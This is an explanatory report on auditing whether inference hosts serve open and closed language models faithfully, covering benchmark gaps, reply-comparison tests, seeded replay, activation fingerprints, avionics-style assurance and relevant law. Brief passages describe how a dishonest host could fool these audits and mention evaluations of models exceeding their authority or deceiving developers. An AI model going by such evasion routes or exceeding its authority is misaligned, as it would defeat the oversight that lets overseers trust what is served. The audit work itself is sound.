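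Small score gaps between hosts may be due to chance, though. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports gpt-oss scores between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, depending on the prompt and the temperature. None of these differences was statistically significant. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so two single runs would have to differ by more than 8 points for the gap to be significant.

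### Results from 2026

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index that compares each host with the company's own deployment of the official weights (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A score of 100% means the host matches that deployment. The index gives equal weight to tool calling, hard academic questions and finding facts in texts of about 100,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published on 9 November, covers 103 endpoints (each is one model on one host) for six open models. It found 24 endpoints statistically below the reference. With 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would put two or three below it, so most of the shortfalls must be real. The long-text test has only 25 questions, and Artificial Analysis raised the number of repeats from 10 to 25 to reduce its noise. The overall score is still uncertain by an average of 4.3 points either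 way, too much to detect the loss of a point or less that careful 8-bit rounding usually causes.

Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows 10 of 15 hosts scoring between 97% and 104% of the reference. Google Vertex was lowest at 78%, followed by Together AI at 81% and Groq at 90%. Amazon scored highest, although it had been one of the weakest hosts in August 2025, when Together AI was among the best. The tests were different, but a host's record from a year ago is a poor guide to its current accuracy.

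Scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash also differed between hosts. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces measurements from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. In early September, DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and 81.3% on a test of tool calling in airline customer service. DigitalOcean scored 75.3% and 58.4%. Sail Research scored 70.8% on GPQA Diamond but 75.2% on tool calling, about the same as most other hosts. A single benchmark can therefore miss a fault that affects only some tasks.

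All 31 outside hosts scored below DeepSeek on tool calling, most by 5 to 7 points. It is unlikely that so many companies made separate mistakes of similar size. More likely, they share open-source software that has a fault, or DeepSeek's service contains something extra, as Moonshot AI's does.

### A statistical test that needs only the replies

Benchmarks need questions with known answers, and a host can change a model's behaviour without changing its benchmark score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test that compares replies instead of scores. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies per prompt from each. Replies vary at random, so the test checks whether the two sets differ more than two sets from the same model would.

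It first needs a measure of similarity between two replies, known as a string kernel (unrelated to the kernels that run on chips). The one that worked best counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. The distance between the two collections is then

D = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the host) − 2 · (average similarity between them)

Suppose the trusted copy returns "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the host returns "the dog sat" twice. The trusted copy's two replies have two words in common, and the host's two replies have three. A reply from the trusted copy and a reply from the host have 1.5 words in common on average. So D = 2 + 3 − (2 × 1.5) = 2.

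The tester can estimate what values of D chance would produce by shuffling all the replies, dividing them into two groups again and recalculating D. Four replies can be split into two pairs in three ways, which give D values of 2, −1 and −1. The true split gives 2, but a random split would also give 2 a third of the time, so four replies are too few to show a difference. With hundreds of replies, chance is very unlikely to produce a large D.

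Gao and colleagues tried the test on Llama and Mistral models with known changes. They used 25 prompts, an average of ten replies per prompt from each side, and up to 50 tokens per reply. At a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. The changes included 4-bit and 8-bit rounding and a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much weaker at telling FP16 from 32-bit arithmetic. It detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about three quarters of swaps between closely related Llama models.

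The kernel treats each position separately, so it can miss errors in how words are combined. If a model writes "red car" half the time and "blue sky" the other half, and a host writes "red sky" and "blue car" equally often, D is zero on average even though the host never writes a correct phrase. Real faults rarely leave the word frequencies at every position unchanged.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or FP16 arithmetic as faithful and set the false alarm rate at 1%. Eleven endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity failed every test. Its Llama 3 8B gave replies that differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The replies also varied less than they should have, possibly because Perplexity used a lower temperature than the customer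 requested. Together AI passed every test, although it disclosed using quantization, which can affect replies. Only one other company disclosed a change that could do so. Percy Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together AI. The group did not share the results with any of the hosts before publication.

The 11 of 31 from 2024 and the 24 of 103 from 2026 don't form a trend, because the 2024 test flags any change in the replies, even a harmless one, while the 2026 index flags only lower accuracy. On programming problems, D explained just 39% of the variation in how far apart two hosts' scores were. A customer can also use the 2024 test on a closed model by comparing this month's replies with last month's. Benchmarks can be used this way too, but the more precise checks below cannot.

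### Replaying a reply with the same seed

An auditor who has the weights can check each token. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the seeded sampling described earlier, in which the seed fixes the noise added to each token's score. The auditor feeds the host's complete reply to a trusted copy of the model, which scores every position in one pass, and adds the noise from the same seed. Both sides should then choose the same token. If they don't, the method records how far the host's token fell below the auditor's choice:

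| Next token after "The capital of Australia is" | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Recorded gap if the host wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 | 0 |
| located | 2.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Sydney | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

In this made-up case, rounding could explain why a host wrote "located", but not why it wrote "Sydney". Without the seed, a checker couldn't count "Sydney" as an error, because a correct model also writes it occasionally. A host that dropped the most likely tokens, as Claude's servers did in 2025, would produce many large gaps.

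More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly, so the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens and compare the result with that of honest servers. Karvonen and colleagues report detection as the area under a curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures below count only thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, and they are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested:

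| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Undisclosed 4-bit rounding is easy to catch, and detecting an 8-bit cache takes a few thousand tokens, which cost a few cents. Karvonen and colleagues note that another 2025 test, which uses no seed and needs about 100 reference replies per prompt, could not reliably detect 8-bit rounding. The average gap did not reveal the small temperature error on this model, but a simpler measure of how likely the host's tokens are did. A dishonest host can fool that simpler measure by adjusting the temperature of a quantized model, but the seeded check still works.

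The results depend on which servers count as honest. The honest group included different GPUs and different numbers of GPUs, which made the temperature error harder to see. It left out Hugging Face's honest implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B because its results differed too much from vLLM's. The average gap was 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit weights. An auditor who used vLLM as the reference could therefore accuse a company of secret quantization when it had only used another well-known library.

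Sampling adds no noise at temperature zero, so an auditor needs no seed. In November 2025 the group used this to examine five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were consistent with the nearly full precision it advertised, and Silicon Flow's with its advertised FP8. Replies from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. An auditor could confirm this by replaying the replies with the old template. A dishonest host could also serve the full model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures, so a lasting check requires hosts to accept seeds and publish their sampling method.

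### Fingerprints of internal values

An auditor can learn little about a host's calculation from the tokens it produces, since a slightly wrong model usually chooses the same ones. The model's internal values are more informative, but they take up too much space to store for every request. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps only the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens, because harmless differences in rounding affect large values least. The auditor runs the model over the finished text and compares the results with the host's values.

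The host also has to record where each value was. TOPLOC saves space by storing a polynomial that passes through all the points, each made up of a position and its value. With only two values, 10 at position 3 and 2 at position 7, the host could send the line y = 16 − 2x. An auditor who finds the largest values at the same positions puts 3 and 7 into the formula and gets back 10 and 2. If the auditor finds them at other positions, the formula gives unrelated numbers. The real method uses whole-number arithmetic and needs 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the full record.

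A floating-point number has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a fraction, which holds the remaining digits. TOPLOC rejects a reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents it compares differ, or if the fractions are too far apart. Across several GPUs and attention kernels, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and a different model caused at least 125. The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at some of the same measurements, which partly explains the perfect score. They found only a small margin between FP8 and bfloat16, and expect to separate the two reliably only when the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software.

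Karvonen and colleagues also offer a fingerprint that randomly combines all the values into a few numbers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly from two tokens, and an FP8 cache from about 16. It needs 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

Neither fingerprint shows where the text came from. A host could write the reply with a small model, then run the large one over it once to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as honest service, but that seems too optimistic, because they also say that a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of outsiders' computers, reports that checking text with TOPLOC can be up to 100 times as fast as generating it. That speed makes both audits and this kind of cheating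 inexpensive.

### What a pass proves

A cryptographic proof would let a host show that it performed a stated calculation without anyone repeating it, but the 2025 system that Karvonen and colleagues cite needed about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Hardware certificates are much more practical. Some processors and GPUs can sign a statement of exactly which code is running, and customers can check it before they send a prompt (Miller 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). This could also work for closed models. But the signed code can still contain mistakes. Phala, which according to Miller serves models only on such protected machines, scored 74.5% on OpenRouter's tool-calling test, well below DeepSeek and close to the ordinary hosts.

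| Check | What the tester needs | What a pass supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks, including Moonshot AI's | Ordinary access | Good results on the tested tasks | The weights or number format, and other tasks |
| Model equality test | Ordinary access and replies from a trusted copy | Similar replies to the tested prompts | Small changes, such as mild rounding |
| Replay with a seed | The weights, and the host's seed and sampling method | The right weights, calculation and choice of tokens | Requests that nobody checked |
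| Fingerprints | The weights, and records from the host | The right model processed the text | Another model may have written it |
| Cryptographic proof | A host able to produce one | The stated calculation took place | The calculation may not be the one the customer wanted |
| Hardware certificate | Special hardware at the host | The stated code ran | Bugs and bad settings in that code |

Whether the stricter checks catch a fault also depends on which input the auditor starts from. gpt-oss takes its reasoning effort from the prompt, so Azure's servers in August 2025 were presumably running the right weights correctly on a prompt that set the effort to medium. An auditor who replayed Azure's prompt would have found nothing wrong, but one who built the prompt from the customer's request with the official template would have seen the replies diverge.

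## What implementation assurance would require of a large model served at scale

An auditor can check a server only against a statement of what it is supposed to run. Avionics developers write such a statement before an aircraft flies, and a company that serves a large language model could do the same. Deciding whether a server matches the statement is harder, because the model's replies are partly random, can run to thousands of tokens and may come from several kinds of chip.

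### The avionics scheme, item by item

Aviation grades a function by the harm its failure could do. This works for a function such as reading runway signs, but a general-purpose model has no single function. The same weights may write a birthday poem and check a drug dose, and the company that serves them often doesn't know which task they are doing. The company could grade behaviours instead. Helping someone build a biological weapon would belong in the strictest grade, and producing a stray Thai character in the lightest. There is no ready method to copy from aviation for the strictest grades, because the first issue of ED-324 stops at level C.

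The next item is the configuration, meaning everything that could change a test result if somebody altered it. Most parts of a served model's configuration have a counterpart on an aircraft:

| Part of the configuration | Counterpart in avionics | What the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Low-level requirements, in the Munich group's scheme | A checksum of the numbers after loading |
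| Number format | Part of the model description | The format of weights, activations and cache, layer by layer |
| Kernels | Executable code | Library versions, type and number of chips, permitted batch sizes |
| Compiler | Compiler | Version and every setting, including the defaults |
| Sampler | Application code | Temperature, top-p threshold and the method of finding the top tokens |
| Prompt template and system prompt | Data processing in the machine learning constituent | The exact text, and the code that fills it in |
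| Safety filters | Safety monitor | Versions, thresholds and what happens to a blocked request |
| Router | None, since a flight computer normally runs one approved configuration | Which requests each group of servers may receive |

A build is one complete set of these choices. A service that uses three kinds of chip and separate servers for long texts has at least six builds of the same model, not counting differences in batch size.

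The ED-324 slides from SAE International and EUROCAE allow a deployed model to count as correct and qualified even with open problem reports, which record known defects. A service would need a similar list, with entries such as its approximate top-k sometimes dropping an unlikely token. The slides also class graphics processors and other supporting hardware as random hardware, apparently because they are thought to fail by chance. No test before release can rule out a failure of this kind, such as a chip that starts to miscalculate after a year in service.

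A reference implementation would correspond to the model description. Valot and colleagues write that writing a description by hand isn't sustainable for very large models, so a company would have to export it. The reference implementation could be a plain program that runs one request at a time in 32-bit arithmetic, with a fixed order of operations. It should use the same rounded weights that the developer evaluated, and programmers who didn't write the serving code should write it, so that the two don't share bugs. It can be slow, because it only has to score finished replies.

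Which tools need qualification under aviation's rule then depends on what the company tests. If it tests every build thoroughly, the quantizer, the compiler and the kernel library need no qualification, because the tests check their output. The test tools may still need qualification. Companies often use a second language model to judge whether a reply complied with a harmful request, and people read only a small share of its verdicts. The worst this judge can do is miss a failure, so it would meet criterion 3 and need TQL-5. To qualify it, the company would write down what the judge has to recognise and test the judge on replies that people have labelled. If the company also used the judge's verdicts to justify dropping tests by human experts, the judge would move to criterion 2. Each new version of the judge would need new evidence.

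### How close the served build has to be

The simplest criterion is identical text. Suppose the served build and the reference choose the same token with probability 0.999 at every step. A reply of 1,000 tokens then matches in full with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So 63% of replies would fail, although most would be as good as the reference's. Batch-invariant kernels can produce identical text on one combination of chips and software, but a company that serves its model on several kinds of chip needs a criterion that allows different wording.

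It could instead limit the change in how often something happens. Let A be any behaviour that a tester can recognise in a finished reply, such as complying with a harmful request. Suppose that after any given text, the two builds' distributions for the next token differ by at most δ in total variation, the measure that Felicio used for compressed models. Two such distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ. With suitably shared random draws, the builds therefore pick the same token with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as their texts have been the same so far. Over L tokens,

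P(the texts differ) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᴸ ≤ Lδ

Identical replies show identical behaviour, so the rate of A can't change by more than the share of replies that differ:

|P_served(A) − P_reference(A)| ≤ Lδ

For δ = 10⁻⁵ and L = 1,000, the limit is 0.01, or one percentage point. If the reference complies with 2% of harmful requests, the served build complies with between 1% and 3%. Unlike any benchmark result, the bound holds for every behaviour, including those that nobody thought to test.

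Lδ serves the same purpose as the budget in the helicopter team's error margin. If the limit for a behaviour is R, the reference has to meet R − Lδ. Valot and colleagues point out that the margin can shrink to zero, and then the implementation has to reproduce the trained model exactly. Limits on rare and serious behaviours come close to requiring this. Even if the reference never misbehaves, a limit of one reply in 10,000 requires δ to be at most 10⁻⁷ for replies of 1,000 tokens, and at most 10⁻⁸ for a model that reasons for 10,000 tokens.

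The true change is usually much smaller than Lδ, because the bound counts every differing reply as a switch in behaviour, always in the same direction. In practice, most differing tokens are harmless, and some replies switch each way. Suppose 10% of the reference's replies show a behaviour, and after any differing token the rest of the reply is a fresh draw with the same odds. The rate then stays at 10% however many texts differ. The bound also uses the worst δ at every step, although one token often has a probability close to 1, and rounding hardly matters there. The bound still holds if a company replaces δ with the average total variation over texts that one of the builds writes.

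Even with averages, the bound is useless for many correct servers. Karvonen and colleagues found that honest servers with the same seed usually agreed on more than 98% of tokens. If two servers disagree on 1% of tokens, the average total variation between them is between about 0.5% and 1%. Over 1,000 tokens, this gives a bound of at least 5, which is uninformative because no rate can change by more than 1. 32-bit arithmetic may achieve a δ of 10⁻⁵, but the δ between ordinary bfloat16 servers on different chips is probably hundreds of times larger.

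Limiting the ratio of the two probabilities doesn't help much either. If every token's probability in one build is within a factor of 1 + η of its probability in the other, the rate of A changes by a factor of at most (1 + η)ᴸ. This suits rare behaviours better because the possible increase is proportional to the original rate. With η = 0.0001 and 1,000 tokens, a rate of one in 10,000 could rise to about 1.1 in 10,000, but with η = 0.01 the factor is about 21,000. The limit also fails if a token falls just inside the top-p threshold on one build and just outside it on the other, because its probability on the second build is then zero.

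Sampling can't prove a value of δ, because δ is a maximum over every possible text and a test covers only some of them. Sampling can also misjudge an average when faults are rare. Suppose a fault drops the most likely token at one position in 10,000, and the total variation there is 0.9. This adds 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the average, nine times the limit in the example above. A test on 1,000 positions would miss the fault nine times out of ten and give an average close to zero. A test on 30,000 positions would probably find it, but only at the batch sizes that trigger it. The company also has to measure after the sampler, because comparing the probabilities that go into the sampler won't reveal a fault that drops the token afterwards.

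The bound is still useful as a guide to what a test result can carry over. Identical bits carry everything over. A small total variation carries over common behaviours but not rare ones, which need direct tests on the build that users get. This leads to different evidence for different changes:

| Change | Evidence before release |
|---|---|
| More servers with the same chips and software | Identical bits on a fixed set of prompts and batch sizes |
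| New kernel, compiler version or chip | Average total variation no larger than between builds already accepted, an explanation for every large single difference, and direct tests of the strictest behaviours |
| New weights or number format | The full set of evaluations |
| New template, system prompt, default setting, filter or routing rule | Tests that start from a customer's request and pass through the public service |

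The last row is necessary because a comparison of token probabilities normally gives both builds the same finished prompt, and some of Claude's worst faults were in the steps that produce the prompt.

### How many replies a test needs

By the 3/n rule, a team needs about 30,000 replies without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000. If one reply fails, the team needs about 47,000 in total. Even if the claim is true, a service that writes 100 million replies a day could produce up to 10,000 failures a day.

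Generating 30,000 replies of 1,000 tokens each would cost $300 at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, or $9,000 for thirty builds. Judging the replies takes more work. If the automated judge misses half of all failures, the team needs 60,000 clean verdicts instead of 30,000. If it wrongly flags one good reply in 1,000, people have to check about 30 false alarms per build. The result applies only to prompts like those in the test.

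If servers give repeatable output, testers can detect faults with far fewer prompts. When 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers, detecting the error with a benchmark would have taken roughly 250,000 questions, based on the made-up accuracy figures used earlier. If every correct server had produced bit-identical output for the same prompt, any difference in the text would have indicated a fault. Sending about 375 prompts through the public router would then have given a 95% chance of catching at least one misrouted request, assuming that the wrong server changes the text, which is likely over hundreds of tokens.

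Without identical bits, a team still gains by giving both builds the same questions. The chance variation then comes only from the questions whose result changes between right and wrong. If f is their share, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

√(f / n)

If the builds disagree on only 1% of questions (f = 1%), about 15,600 questions are enough for a drop of 0.16 points to equal two standard errors. At ordinary temperatures and without shared seeds, f can easily reach 10%, and the team then needs ten times as many questions.

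### Three positions on where to put the effort

Some engineers would put most of the effort into qualifying the tools or allowing only a restricted set. The best argument for this is that every build inherits the faults of its tools, so repairing a compiler protects every build that uses it. Restricting the kernels to a fixed order of additions also strengthens the other checks, because a team can then treat any changed bit as a fault. DeepSeek has shown that one company can write such kernels for a whole model with little loss of speed.

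Full DO-330-style qualification is much less realistic, for the same reasons as with PyTorch. A company that serves a model also can't keep one version for years, as an avionics project can. Qualification would be hardest for companies that rent whatever chips are available.

The second position is to verify each build and leave the tools unqualified, as aviation does with compilers. A good test doesn't depend on anyone guessing which tool will fail. The same 30,000 replies can expose a compiler bug, a wrong template or a badly rounded weight. The method also works with closed libraries and new chips, because nobody has to examine their internals. But the number of tests grows with the number of builds, and a build that passes at one batch size may fail at another. Anthropic's tests before release missed all three of Claude's faults in 2025.

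Supporters of live monitoring can argue that a server, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often return to last week's software within minutes. Live operation also involves prompts, batch sizes and ageing chips that no test covers. A service with 10 million replies a day produces 30,000 in under five minutes, so it can detect a common fault sooner than most test teams could set up an experiment.

Users receive faulty replies until the company rolls back the software. At 10 million replies a day, a fault that affects one in 10,000 spoils about 40 replies if the rollback takes an hour and 30,000 if it takes a month. Claude's faults lasted for weeks because the company could roll back only after it had recognised them. Even an hour is too long for some behaviours, because a rollback can't restore files that an agent has deleted or take back instructions that somebody has copied.

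| | Restrict or qualify the tools | Verify each build | Monitor and roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, plus slower servers unless the company optimises its own kernels | Moderate, but repeated for every build | Low before release, with users bearing part of it |
| Release speed | Slowest, since every new tool version needs new evidence | Hours to days per build | Fastest |
| Hardware variety | Poor | Good, though the number of tests grows | Good, if each type of chip gets enough traffic |

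Verifying each build is the most sensible basis for a large service because it is the only one of the three approaches that gives direct evidence of what users will get before they get it. Restricting the toolchain is worthwhile where it makes that evidence more precise, for instance by fixing the order of additions on each type of chip. Full qualification makes sense only for small programs with clear requirements, such as the code that fills in the prompt template or selects the top tokens. Monitoring has to cover chips and routers because they can fail after every test has passed, but it can't replace testing before release for behaviours that cause irreversible harm.

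### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) to show how they comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for models released before August 2025.

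The code's safety chapter doesn't require companies to serve the same build they evaluated, and it doesn't mention number formats, kernels or compilers. Several of its general provisions come close to such a requirement. Risk assessment should consider the system architecture, the surrounding software and the computing resources available when the model runs. Evaluations have to "match the expected use context", and the code gives scaffolding and access to tools as examples. Companies can show that a result applies outside the laboratory by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. A company that tested in bfloat16 and served in 4 bits would arguably have to record that difference.

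Providers also have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including its system prompt and the versions on the market. If a deliberate change to the model materially undermines the case that its risks are acceptable, the provider has to repeat the full risk assessment before releasing the change. The code's examples of relevant changes include further training, new tools and more computation per answer. A quantized copy that refused fewer harmful requests should also count, because its tendencies would have changed. But the provider would have to test the copy's refusals to find this out, and the code doesn't require a new test just because the number format has changed.

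The code offers lighter duties, including an exemption from independent evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The provider must show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and that no known difference would materially increase the risk. The benchmark condition is designed to catch a more capable model, so it would miss a quantized copy that scores the same but refuses less often, as some copies in Kadadekar's study did. Such a copy would fail the second condition only if the provider knew about the difference.

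A provision on theft comes closest to aviation's configuration index. Providers must account for all stored copies of unreleased weights, and the code suggests keeping an internal register of every device and location that holds them. A company could add the number format, software versions and routing rules to the same register. It would then know what each server runs as well as where the weights are stored.

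California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A developer can therefore set its own rule for whether 4-bit rounding counts. The transparency section has no requirement that the served build match the tested one.

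New York's RAISE Act uses the same trigger. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought the act close to California's law, and its transparency section does not mention builds either. The earlier version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required developers to keep test records detailed enough "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". Replicating a test properly requires the number format and sampling settings, so developers would probably have had to record much of the configuration. The amended transparency section no longer contains this duty. New York could restore something like it, because the regulator may consider additional reporting requirements, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). California's regulator has no similar power. The amended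 act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it published results for one build while knowing that the served one was much more dangerous, but probably not if it had never compared the two. The duty to report incidents would not normally cover weeks of degraded answers like Claude's either, because it applies to events such as deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

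### What recent system cards disclose

Developers publish their evaluations in system cards, and recent ones distinguish between a model and the configuration that customers use. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has some safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, most evaluations in the system card report Mythos 5's results. This is reasonable for measuring dangerous capabilities, because the safeguards can only hide them, but the results are weaker evidence of the quality of the answers that Fable 5's customers receive.

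The served configuration also included a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic used in place of Fable 5 to answer queries on some sensitive topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that every independent evaluation it covers had some prompts refused or answered by Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so a tester who read only the answers could have attributed Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

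A further safeguard was harder to detect. Anthropic limited Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models in ways that "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage from its card quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. The summary by jc-aiwiki lists altered prompts, changes to the model's internal values and small sets of extra weights among the methods, and gives the affected share as about 0.03% of traffic. The served build deliberately differed from the evaluated one for those requests. An auditor would need about 10,000 random requests for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the 3/n rule.

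OpenAI's documents disclose similar distinctions. In one test of whether models exceed their authority, *GPT-6 Astra* gives a figure of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards", which is a different configuration from the one customers used.

When a developer updates a served model, it may not publish evidence about the new version until after release. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published safety results for the change on 27 October, in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company may have run the tests before the release, but for 24 days outsiders had no published results for the model they were using. A year later, OpenAI issued a separate card for an update to two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The card for its current models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes a change log.

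These disclosures cover versions and safeguards, which developers change deliberately. Compilers, kernels and batch sizes are more likely to change a model by accident. OpenAI and Moonshot AI have gone further on number formats for some open-weight models by evaluating the rounded weights they released. For closed models, the most promising development may be the simulated deployment described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which uses the company's internal coding traffic to forecast misbehaviour. Replaying real requests can test templates and default settings as well as the weights, provided the requests pass through the same servers and router that customers use.
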